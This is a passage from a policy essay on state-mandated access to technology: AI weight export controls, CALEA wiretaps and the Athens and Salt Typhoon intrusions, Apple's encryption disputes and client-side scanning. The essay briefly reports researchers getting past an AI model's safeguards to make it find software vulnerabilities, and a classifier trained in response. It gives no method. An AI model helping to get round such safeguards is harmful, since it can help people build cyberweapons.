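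He also relies on an objection that the legal scholar Orin Kerr made to the Junger decision in 2000, which is that anything conveys information about itself. Letting someone take a new padlock apart may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

In comments to the US government that it led with Mozilla, the digital-rights group CDT (2024) warned that courts might find that export controls on model weights unconstitutionally restrict scientific discussion. EFF argues that software conveys ideas and technical knowledge as well as performing tasks, and that people need access to such tools to express themselves. *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 decision about a program that unlocked DVDs, partly supports their position. The Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covers even object code when one programmer shares it with another who can understand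 it. Researchers study weights with the help of software, and they share altered versions so that others can check their results.

Krause's ruling of February 2026 offers a way to distinguish these cases. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. It said judges should ask what kind of code it is, who is sending it to whom, how they will use it, and what, if anything, it communicates. The company lost because it had not explained what its files were or did, so the court never decided whether gun files are speech.

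Under that test, a university laboratory that posts a model so that colleagues can study its inner workings has a reasonable claim, and a company that posts one for customers to run has a weaker one. The test may not last, because Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code needs any further sign of expressiveness, and says the appeals courts disagree on the question. In September the Court ordered New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

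Even if courts treat model weights as speech, they could uphold a safeguard mandate. The Second Circuit upheld the restriction on the DVD program because the law targeted what the code made a computer do. The government could make the same argument about a model that helps someone make a virus. A developer might answer that a rule about which questions a model must refuse regulates the content of text, and that such rules normally have to meet a stricter standard.

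Courts may also take into account that publication is permanent. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes an earlier ruling in which judges refused to let Defense Distributed publish its files while the case continued. If they wrongly allowed publication, nobody could recall the files, whereas a wrongful delay would do only temporary harm. The same reasoning would apply to model weights.

### Export rules for AI models

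The Commerce Department first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule did not apply to any published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, on the grounds that an adversary would have no reason to steal them when it could download a better model for free. As open-weight models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones.

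The department said it did not restrict published weights because, for the time being, their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule because the rule "stifled American innovation". The rescission also removed the category for model weights, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

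Thirteen months later the same administration used export law against a model that nobody could download. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required it to cut off access for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

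The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, saying that weaker models, including some already public, could find the same flaws. EFF made a similar point and added that the order kept the best tools from people who repair such flaws.

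The legal basis was uncertain too. The letter applied to all foreigners, but it cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few named countries. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or source code, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. According to Harvard Law Review, it is a stretch to call a model's answer a release of its technology. The department might have replied that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers.

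The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users got Fable back the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

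One letter to Anthropic made Fable unavailable worldwide on the same day. That could not have happened with PGP, and three years of investigating Zimmermann did not remove a single copy from a foreign computer. The same letter would have achieved just as little against a model whose weights were already public.

The shutdown also gave customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that businesses, especially in Europe, began looking for alternatives to American closed models, and that more American companies were discussing open ones. The most capable open models were Chinese, and some people in Washington already wanted to stop American companies from using them.

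## Wiretap access built into telephone networks, 1994 to the present

In October 1994, three months after the Clinton administration cut Clipper back to voice calls, Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) (U.S. Congress, 1994). The law, which is still in force, requires telephone companies to build their networks so that they can tap a customer's line when a court orders it. Police had tapped calls for decades by attaching a wire to the suspect's line. Digital switches, mobile phones and call forwarding made that harder, because a suspect's calls no longer all ran through one pair of wires.

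### What carriers must be able to do

A carrier must be able to isolate one customer's calls and let the government listen as they happen. It must also be able to provide the numbers involved in each call, and to deliver the calls and numbers to a location away from its premises. The customer should not notice the wiretap, and the carrier must protect the privacy of calls that the order does not cover.

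Congress left the design to industry in CALEA, which gives the police no power to demand a particular design or forbid a new service. A carrier complies if it follows a technical standard published by an industry body, and anyone who thinks the standard inadequate can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, to write another. Congress was trying to preserve a narrow wiretapping capability without sacrificing privacy or holding up new technology, according to a passage quoted in a guide for engineers from the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP (2002).

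*The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, explains how a tap works in a common type of switch, Ericsson's AXE. A switch is a large computer that connects one phone to another. When a court order arrives, a phone company employee enters the tap in a management program, which keeps a list of requested taps. Whenever the target makes or receives a call, a second program, inside the switch, copies the digitized speech and sends the copy to the police. The switch keeps its own list of active taps, so an auditor can compare the two lists to look for taps that nobody requested.

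Under section 105 of CALEA, a carrier must ensure that anyone who activates a tap on its switching premises has a court order or other legal authority, and that one of the carrier's own employees takes part. The FBI therefore cannot turn on a tap from its own offices without the carrier. The Act also required the FCC to make carriers keep records of every interception. Those records help expose abuse, but they would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

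Congress authorised $500 million over four years to pay carriers for modifying equipment installed by the start of 1995. If the government did not pay to modify an old switch, the carrier could leave it unchanged until replacing or significantly upgrading it. Carriers normally had to pay for modifying newer equipment themselves, unless the FCC found that compliance was not reasonably achievable. They could ask the FCC for permission to raise their charges, which could pass part of the cost on to telephone customers.

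### Why the government could enforce it

In 1994, a limited number of companies that the FCC already regulated provided phone service. They bought their switches from a few large manufacturers and kept them in buildings that customers could not enter. CALEA requires manufacturers to supply the features needed for wiretaps at a reasonable charge. A judge can fine a company up to $10,000 for each day it disobeys an order to comply. Customers cannot remove these features from the switches, whereas Clipper's users controlled the software around the chip.

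Congress also left out the requirements most likely to draw opposition. A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. A phone company could therefore sell encryption to which it held no key, and CALEA did nothing to revive key escrow. The Act also exempted "information services", a category that includes electronic messaging.

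One clause allowed the FCC to treat a company as a carrier if its service replaced "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and doing so was in the public interest. In 2005, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the agency used the clause to cover broadband companies that run their own networks and internet phone services that connect with ordinary telephone numbers. This was a large extension of a telephone law, but it did not cover messaging apps.

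### The Athens affair

In August 2004, intruders began using Ericsson's interception software to tap about a hundred phones on the Vodafone Greece network, including those of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

Vodafone Greece had not bought Ericsson's wiretapping product, but a switch software upgrade that Ericsson delivered in January 2003 included the part that copies calls. The program for managing wiretaps was an optional extra. To activate the function properly, Vodafone would have had to pay millions of dollars for additional hardware, software and passwords, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2006). Vodafone's network could therefore tap its customers, but its staff lacked the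 normal tool for supervising taps.

Ericsson sold its switches in many countries, some of which required interception, and it seems to have shipped the basic interception function to every customer. Greek law probably wasn't the reason Vodafone's switches in Greece had it, because the decree that set out the country's interception procedures took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone ordered the removal of the intruders' software. If so, mandates in some countries created a risk for phone users in another.

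The intruders installed their program in three exchanges in the ten days before the Olympic Games opened in Athens. Phone companies run these exchanges for years without a restart, so Ericsson designed them to let technicians change the software while it runs. Each of about 1,760 program modules has a small spare area. A technician changes what a module does by replacing one instruction with a jump to new code in that area. The intruders changed 29 modules this way, and their code was equivalent to about 6,500 lines.

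Their program used Ericsson's copying function directly, without the management program. It sent the copied calls to mobile phones that the intruders had registered that summer, and it stored the targets' numbers in a part of memory hidden from the rest of the switch. When technicians listed the running modules, the altered list left out the ones involved in interception. An intruder could stop the switch from logging what he did next by typing a harmless command followed by six spaces. Vodafone's encryption did not prevent the interception because it protected calls only on the radio link between a phone and the base station.

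An update to the program on 24 January 2005 exposed the intruders by stopping some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson's engineers found the list of tapped numbers in one of the snapshots that the switch regularly makes of its memory. They told Vodafone on 4 March. Four days later, Vodafone's chief executive ordered the software's removal, which almost certainly warned the intruders and ended the police's chance of locating the phones that received the copies.

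Much of the other evidence was lost too. The switches kept their transaction logs for only five days, to leave space for billing data. During the investigation, Vodafone wiped two servers' access logs in an upgrade and destroyed the visitors' books for the relevant period. The Greek privacy authority fined the company €76 million in December 2006. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who was responsible. Others had suspected Vodafone's staff, a local contractor that wrote much of Ericsson's switch software, and American intelligence agencies.

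The Athens affair is the best-documented case of someone turning a lawful interception function against the people who were supposed to control it. Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* recounts that Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, thought the affair showed that such functions are inviting targets. Steven Bellovin, another computer scientist, agreed but put more emphasis on logging and procedure, which Vodafone had handled badly. How much Ericsson's code helped the intruders is less clear. They were able to write 6,500 lines of hidden software for an obscure kind of switch, so they might well have written a copying function too, though that would have taken longer and given them more code to hide.

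### Salt Typhoon

On 5 October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had penetrated several American broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. According to NBC DFW's *China-linked security breach targeted U.S. wiretap systems, WSJ reports*, the hackers may have had access for months or longer to networks that the government uses for lawful requests.

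Other accounts of the same article differed on how much the hackers had obtained. Schneier wrote in *China Possibly Hacking US "Lawful Access" Backdoor* (2024) that the hackers "might have accessed" the wiretap systems required by CALEA, and Axios' *What you need to know about the Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) was similarly cautious. Reuters wrote that they had "obtained information" from those systems (*WSJ*, Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024).

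The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, reported in a joint statement that November that the attackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The attackers had also copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders.

The theft of material connected with court-ordered surveillance is therefore documented, but the two agencies did not specify whether this meant recordings, the names of people under surveillance, or records that investigators had asked for. Names alone could tell a foreign government which of its agents the FBI was watching. The agencies also did not report that the attackers had turned on taps of their own, as the intruders in Athens did. It is reasonable to suspect that they did, because they were in the right networks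 and obtained private communications, but an attacker who controls a carrier's routers can also copy traffic without touching the wiretap equipment.

The FCC found that the attackers had infiltrated at least eight American communications companies through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Its account does not support Schneier's inference, drawn from the Journal's wording, that they came through an intermediary that handles wiretap requests.

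The US government knew about some of the weaknesses in American phone networks before the Salt Typhoon hacks. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a report that CISA commissioned in 2022 and then withheld for four years. The report warned of "major structural vulnerabilities", including in SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to communicate with one another. Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. That may be too optimistic, because two former officials told Gallagher that the attackers had not used SS7 to break in, though one said it had helped with early reconnaissance.

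### Who has to secure the wiretap systems

In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 of CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception, including by foreign hackers. Carriers were unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords, requiring two-factor authentication and limiting each employee's access, and they would probably also break the law if they failed to fix known flaws. The FCC wanted these measures applied across the whole company, since an attacker might enter through an office computer or a supplier and move from there towards the surveillance systems.

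The FCC also proposed rules that would require a wider group of communications companies to write and follow security plans. The privacy group EPIC described the ruling favourably in *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) and later opposed the carriers' request to withdraw it.

The FCC granted that request on 20 November 2025, by two votes to one, and dropped the proposed rules. It held that the January ruling had misread CALEA. Section 105 covers interception within a carrier's "switching premises", which is much less than its whole network. Courts have also read "interception" in wiretap law to mean capturing a communication in transit, so the section does not cover stored data. The FCC also concluded that it could enforce CALEA only through formal rules, which it had not adopted.

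These legal arguments are respectable, particularly the one about switching premises. The FCC also argued on practical grounds that a single vague standard would burden small carriers without specifying which flaws to fix first. It preferred to rely on cooperation from carriers, which had agreed to patch equipment faster, review who had access and search harder for intruders. Some already had security duties under state law and rules for public companies. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the carriers' trade groups welcomed the change and called the January requirements "prescriptive and counterproductive".

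Gomez, the commissioner who voted against, replied in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that Salt Typhoon had shown how little incentive companies have to fix such vulnerabilities. She had a point, because the government requires carriers to maintain a wiretapping capability and can have them fined if they don't, but after November 2025 it left much of the security around that capability to voluntary promises.

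The FBI has had trouble protecting its own systems. On 17 February 2026, it noticed irregular activity on the network it uses to manage wiretaps and collect call data. Greig reports in *FBI investigating 'suspicious activities' on agency network following February incident* that the attackers allegedly entered through an internet provider that worked for the bureau. The network held electronic surveillance data and personal details of the people concerned, and the FBI classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026).

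In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms still had equipment and data-centre space in the United States despite earlier crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. A lawsuit brought the 2022 CISA report to light only in November 2026. Neither Salt Typhoon nor the FBI breach led Congress to drop the requirement for wiretap access.

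### Is poor security a separate fault?

Defenders of CALEA can answer that investigators rely on these systems. Courts authorised thousands of wiretaps in 2010, and without a built-in function the police would have to negotiate a technical solution with a carrier while the suspect's calls went unmonitored. Congress feared this when it passed the Act.

They can also argue that the breaches were failures of ordinary security. Salt Typhoon used known flaws that carriers should have fixed. Phone companies keep call records for billing whether or not they have to support wiretaps, and they would have a list of court orders even if they still tapped phones by hand. The recommendations of Prevelakis and Spinellis partly support this view. They called for regular audits, a separate computer to protect the logs, and close outside supervision like that of airlines, but not for an end to lawful interception.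 They also suggested searching call logs for patterns, because in Athens each tapped call coincided with a call to one of the intruders' phones.

Good security would have helped, but it is hard to achieve. The intruders in Athens kept the tapped numbers out of the switch's official list, so an auditor who compared that list with the court orders might have found nothing wrong. If the FCC was right in January 2025 that attackers can reach a wiretap system through an office computer or a supplier, a carrier has to secure nearly everything it runs to protect one function that the government requires. Carriers should do that anyway, but many didn't, and a legislature has to judge a mandate by the security that companies are likely to provide.

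Forensic records from Salt Typhoon could settle part of the argument. If the attackers collected calls through the interception equipment, CALEA gave them a tool they would otherwise have had to build. If they copied the calls from routers they already controlled, they would probably have obtained the same calls without any mandate. Evidence that they got wiretap data from even one carrier that had patched its equipment and controlled access properly would seriously weaken the claim that ordinary good practice is enough.

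The benefits also need better evidence. The number of wiretaps shows that investigators use them, but not how many cases would have failed without the carrier's help. CALEA's exemption for old switches might allow a rough test. For some years after the requirements took effect in 1998, some exchanges may have had the built-in function while others were still exempt. Researchers could compare wiretap orders served on the two kinds of exchange to see how often the police had to give up and how often they got the evidence some other way.

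## Orders to Apple and other device makers, 2016 to 2026

CALEA allows companies to sell encryption to which they hold no key, and Apple began doing this with the iPhone in September 2014. Until then, it could extract much of the data from a locked phone that police sent in with a warrant. New system software encrypted more of that data with keys that depended on the owner's passcode, which Apple did not know. Google announced a similar change to Android. Forno connects both decisions with Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance.

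### What investigators lose

A wiretap captures what people say after a court approves it, but a phone may hold years of earlier messages, photographs and location records. If a suspect uses end-to-end encryption, the phone may also be the only place where police can read the messages.

Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, made the investigators' case in a January 2018 speech, printed in *FBI Director Christopher Wray's Remarks on Encryption* (Kahn, 2018). He said that in the year to September 2017 the FBI failed to open 7,775 devices it had legal authority to search, more than half of those it tried. Critics had suggested that records of who called whom were a good substitute for the contents of devices. Wray replied that people's words can be evidence in court, but the mere fact that they are associated isn't.

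He thought secure access was possible, and gave the example of Symphony, a messaging service for banks. Four banks had agreed with their New York regulator to keep copies of their messages for seven years and to deposit spare keys with independent custodians. But a phone maker would have to do this for hundreds of millions of customers, while the banks were keeping their own business records. The banks' arrangement is close to the kind of small system that Abelson and colleagues had called easy in 1998.

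Four months later the FBI admitted that its figure was wrong. It had combined three databases and counted many phones more than once, according to WLRN's *FBI Over-Counted Encrypted Phones Connected To Crimes* (2018). Axios put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000, with an estimate of 1,200. If 1,200 is right, the FBI's figure was about six and a half times the true number. The share of phones it could not open would then fall from more than half to about a tenth, assuming it counted the total correctly. The Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn (2018) pointed out that officials had used the inflated numbers in speeches and congressional testimony since at least June 2017. The FBI promised a recount but doesn't seem to have published one.

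The FBI's miscount of locked phones weakened its claim of urgency more than its underlying argument, since a single phone can decide a murder case. But even with an accurate count, Congress would not know how many investigations had failed because phones were locked.

### One iPhone in San Bernardino

On 2 December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a gunfight with police the same day. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that the husband's employer, the county, had issued to him. Apple was able to give investigators the phone's backups from iCloud, its online storage service, because it held the keys to them. The last backup was made six weeks before the attack. The county had reset the account's password at the FBI's request, which prevented the phone from making a new backup.

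The FBI could not break the phone's encryption, but it could hope to guess the passcode. The phone combined the passcode with a secret number built into its processor, so the guessing had to take place on the phone itself, at about 80 milliseconds a try:

four digits: 10^4 × 80 ms = 800 s ≈ 13 minutes

six digits: 10^6 × 80 ms = 80,000 s ≈ 22 hours

Apple's software prevented this by imposing longer and longer waits after wrong guesses, and it could erase the phone's keys after ten.

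On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of its system software that disabled the erasure, removed the waits and let the FBI enter guesses electronically instead of by hand. The FBI could not write the program itself, because an iPhone runs only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. Apple could keep the program on its own premises and make it check the phone's serial number, so that it would run only on that phone.

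Apple never said that it could not write the program, and it estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. Its main practical objection was that more orders would follow. The Manhattan district attorney alone had 175 iPhones he could not open, and adapting the program to each would take only a new serial number and a new signature. Apple would have had to handle such requests routinely, and it feared that the program would leak or that other governments would demand it too.

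Apple also objected on legal grounds. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders. Apple replied that Congress had considered such duties but had not imposed them on phone makers. Drawing on rulings like Junger's, it also argued that forcing engineers to write and sign code was forcing them to speak. On 29 February, a judge in Brooklyn refused the government a similar order in a drug case, largely on the ground that Congress had not granted the power.

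No higher court settled the question. On 21 March, the day before the California hearing, the Justice Department asked for a delay because an outside party had offered a way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data and dropped the case. James Comey, the FBI director at the time, hinted that the method had cost over $1 million. News outlets reported that the phone contained nothing important.

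In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general examined whether the FBI had needed Apple's help. He found that the unit responsible had not asked all its colleagues and their contractors for help until very late, when one contractor was already most of the way to a solution. New America's *FBI Admits its Claims of “Going Dark” Were Overblown* reads the findings as proof that the bureau had stalled, but the inspector general did not find that officials had lied to the court or to Congress about what they could do.

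Breaking into phones through flaws the maker hadn't found became the usual alternative to an access mandate. By 2018 police could buy an unlocking tool for $30,000, according to New America. This method doesn't alter other people's phones, but it works only until the maker finds the flaw, and it gives police a reason not to report the flaw. Two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, made that objection in a 2018 essay, according to *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* (Martin, 2026). They preferred access with the company's help.

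### Doormats and ghosts

*Keys Under Doormats*, by fifteen cryptographers and computer scientists, appeared in July 2015, before the San Bernardino attack. Most of them had written the 1997 study of key recovery, and they repeated its warnings about complexity and concentrated targets. They thought the danger had grown because people by then kept so much of their lives online.

Engineering practice had also changed. More services discarded session keys straight after use, which an access mandate would prevent. Many also used a single key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody had altered it. An investigator who obtained such a key could forge messages as well as read them, which would make the messages easier to challenge as evidence in court.

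The report's hardest question was how a company with customers in both the United States and China would decide whose warrants to obey. If American police could get into a phone, Chinese police would ask for the same access. The report also criticized officials for offering no design specific enough to test. Its own argument was therefore general, based on past failures such as Athens, and could not prove that every possible scheme would fail.

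Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a design in 2018. Each phone would store its passcode encrypted so that only the manufacturer could read it. Police who had the phone and a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it and send it back. The phone would then become permanently read-only, so that police could not plant evidence on it or return it without the owner noticing. The design ruled out remote surveillance, which was an improvement on key recovery. Critics replied that the manufacturer would have to use its master key thousands of times a year, under pressure from many police forces, and that a single theft of the key would expose every phone it had sold. Ozzie's supporters pointed out that Apple already guards a signing key of comparable value, though few people need access to that key.

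The GCHQ officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, were concerned with live messages. Their essay proposed the "ghost" participant described earlier, which they compared to the crocodile clips police once attached to telephone wires. To add one, a service would change only its directory, which supplies each phone with the recipients' encryption keys.

In May 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, published a reply. They wrote that the service would have to hide the participant it added, which meant building software that could mislead users about who was in a conversation. They argued that nobody could then rely on the app to show who was listening, and that a corrupt employee or an intruder could use the same function. Levy answered that the proposal was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion.

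The critics were right about trust, but the ghost proposal relied on a weakness that already existed. Most users never checked their contacts' keys, so a dishonest service could have added a listener anyway. In 2023 WhatsApp and Apple each introduced ways for phones to check automatically that the directory gives everyone the same keys, which makes a ghost much harder to hide. A ghost mandate would probably have prevented this fix. According to Forno, France more recently considered a similar requirement, but legislators removed it after security experts and civil liberties groups objected.

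### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia tried to address the security objection in the law. Its Assistance and Access Act, which Parliament passed in December 2018, created three ways for agencies to get help from technology companies. An agency can ask for voluntary help. It can also issue a compulsory assistance notice if the company is already able to help. If the company would have to build something new, the attorney-general can issue a capability notice with the communications minister's approval. A company that disobeys a notice faces a fine of about A$10 million, and anyone who reveals a request or notice without permission can go to prison for up to five years.

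None of these can require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or leave one unrepaired. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one affecting "a whole class of technology", but excludes weaknesses introduced selectively into devices connected with a particular person. Another clause forbids anything likely to endanger the security of other people's information.

Under this wording, the exclusion would seem to cover Apple's San Bernardino program, because it was meant for one man's phone. But if Apple was right that the program might leak, the clause about other people's information would forbid it. Whoever applies the definition must therefore decide the disputed question of how likely a targeted tool is to leak.

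No court seems to have applied the definition. The home affairs department's annual reports record seven voluntary requests by police and crime agencies in the first seven months and eleven in the following year, with no compulsory ones. These figures exclude the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, whose director said in 2020 that it had used the powers fewer than 20 times. That year James Renwick, then the independent monitor of security laws, recommended that a new body led by a retired judge approve compulsory notices and that Parliament clarify the definition.

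This modest record doesn't support predictions that the Act would quickly ruin encryption in Australia. It also provides little evidence of how well the ban works, since companies can decline a voluntary request. They may agree more readily when a compulsory notice could follow, but the annual reports cannot show whether they do.

### Britain's notices to Apple

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a British minister issue a technical capability notice, which can require a company to change its services so it can carry out warrants. The changes can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company must not reveal that the notice exists.

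The dispute with Apple concerns iCloud. By default, Apple holds the keys to customers' backups, so it can turn over their contents in response to a warrant, as it did after the San Bernardino shooting. In December 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting that keeps the keys to backups, photos and notes only on the customer's devices.

In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, secretly gave Apple a notice, which The Washington Post revealed on 7 February. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, court documents described Apple as having to remove protection where "reasonably practicable" and provide data under a warrant, including data protected by ADP, for users anywhere in the world. Later in February Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain. It could not tell customers why, but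 repeated that it had never built a backdoor and never would.

The American government objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". Martin notes that the demand's reported scope also appeared to conflict with an agreement under which neither country deliberately targets the other's citizens for data. Britain dropped the demand after months of negotiations, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. On 1 October 2025 the Financial Times reported a second notice, this one limited to British users. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* says outsiders did not know whether "British" meant citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

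Apple had challenged the first notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Five days after the Financial Times report, the tribunal dismissed the case, citing a "change in circumstances". Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer quoted by Computer Weekly, suggested that Apple might have decided it could not beat an order confined to Britain. Apple filed a new challenge in July 2026, which is evidence against his suggestion.

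On 19 November 2026, three Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges confirmed that the Home Office had given Apple a notice, whose existence the government had fought to keep secret (*Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026). They wrote, "Anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They also found that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers while the Home Office officially refused to comment.

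The judges did not publish the notice or decide whether it was lawful. They expect to rule on its lawfulness after a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple will argue, among other things, that the power does not extend to interception outside Britain and cannot be used to regulate what security a company offers its customers. In early December 2026, new users in Britain still could not turn on ADP, while customers elsewhere could.

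### Withdrawing the product

Apple could withdraw ADP instead of building a new way in or openly defying the order. Once a customer's data returns to the default setting, Apple holds the keys and can answer a warrant. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing ADP. A government spokesperson's statement after the ruling fits this reading, describing the notice as one that "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators.

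However, withdrawing the feature in one country could not satisfy a demand for worldwide access. It became a workable answer only after American pressure had apparently narrowed the order to British users. A company without such a powerful ally, or with more to lose by dropping the feature, would have found it harder to refuse.

Apple's withdrawal was also incomplete. Apple cannot turn off ADP for people in Britain who had already enabled it, because it does not have their keys. It says on its support page that they will eventually have to disable the setting themselves to keep their accounts. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that Apple had set no deadline as of 19 November. In *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*, the blogger Tsai (2026) wonders whether Apple will ever enforce the rule.

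A careful criminal can also turn off iCloud backups and keep an encrypted copy on a home computer, but many criminals are not careful, so police will still get evidence from the default setting. Withdrawing ADP harms law-abiding customers who wanted it as protection against a theft of data from Apple. Withdrawing an open-weight AI model would achieve much less, because people in the country could keep the copies they had and download others from abroad.

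### Judging a secret order

Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, because some suspects will leave a service if they know that the police can read it. The government's lawyer told the tribunal that confirming the notice would help hostile actors. But Levy and Robinson had written in 2018 that the workings of such a scheme would probably become public anyway, and they did not expect criminals to abandon a service just because they had learned of the scheme. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security quoted by Martin, distinguishes between a live police operation and a notice that removes a service from millions of people.

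The policy made it hard for anyone to test the government's case. The tribunal had planned to hear the campaign groups' challenge on "assumed facts", because the Home Office would not confirm the real ones. The groups' lawyer complained in Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* that they were "forced to sustain the fiction that the order does not exist". In February 2026 Britain's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could refuse to confirm that it held information about a notice. According to Figueiredo's *End of Apple’s UK encryption dispute sheds little light* (2026), other companies learned little about what the government might require of them.

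Outsiders cannot examine what the British notice requires Apple to build or preserve, or whether the officials who approved it understood the risks. The NSA was more open about Clipper. It lent Blaze the hardware and let him publish his findings, so engineers could see within months how the access mechanism failed.

Its benefits are just as hard to assess. The government could publish how many warrants failed because a suspect had turned on ADP, without identifying any investigation. Given the FBI's miscount, someone independent of the Home Office would have to check the figure.

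## Scanning private messages for illegal material, 2021 to 2026

Client-side scanning checks everyone's pictures or messages to find suspects, whereas a warrant for someone's iCloud backup targets a person investigators already suspect. Governments want client-side scanning mainly to find images of child sexual abuse. Companies that can read their customers' messages have searched them for such images for years, and in 2023 Britain's National Crime Agency credited the companies' reports with about 800 arrests a month. End-to-end encryption prevents those searches unless they move to the user's device.

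### Apple's plan for the iPhone

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photographs for known images of child abuse. It planned to check only photographs that a phone was about to upload to iCloud, but a messaging app could use the same procedure.

The phone would first reduce each photograph to a 96-bit fingerprint with a program called NeuralHash. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint changes completely if one pixel changes, so anyone could defeat it by resaving the picture. NeuralHash used a neural network trained to give a resized or recoloured picture the same fingerprint as the original.

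The phone would then compare the fingerprint with a list of known images. Apple would list only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-protection organisations in different countries, one of them NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Encryption would keep the phone's owner from reading the list, and the phone could not determine whether a picture had matched. It would attach to each upload an encrypted "voucher" containing a small copy of the picture.

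Apple could not open those copies until an account had about 30 matches. Each matching voucher would give Apple one point on a secret curve:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₂₉x²⁹

Here s is the key that opens the copies, and the phone chooses the other numbers at random. Thirty points determine the curve, and therefore s, while 29 points leave every value of s equally likely. An Apple employee would then use the key to view the copies. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report its owner to NCMEC.

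The threshold was there to absorb mistakes. In Apple's own test, NeuralHash wrongly matched three of 100 million ordinary photographs. For its calculations Apple assumed a much worse rate, one in a million. An account with a million photographs would then have one false match on average, and if false matches were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be about

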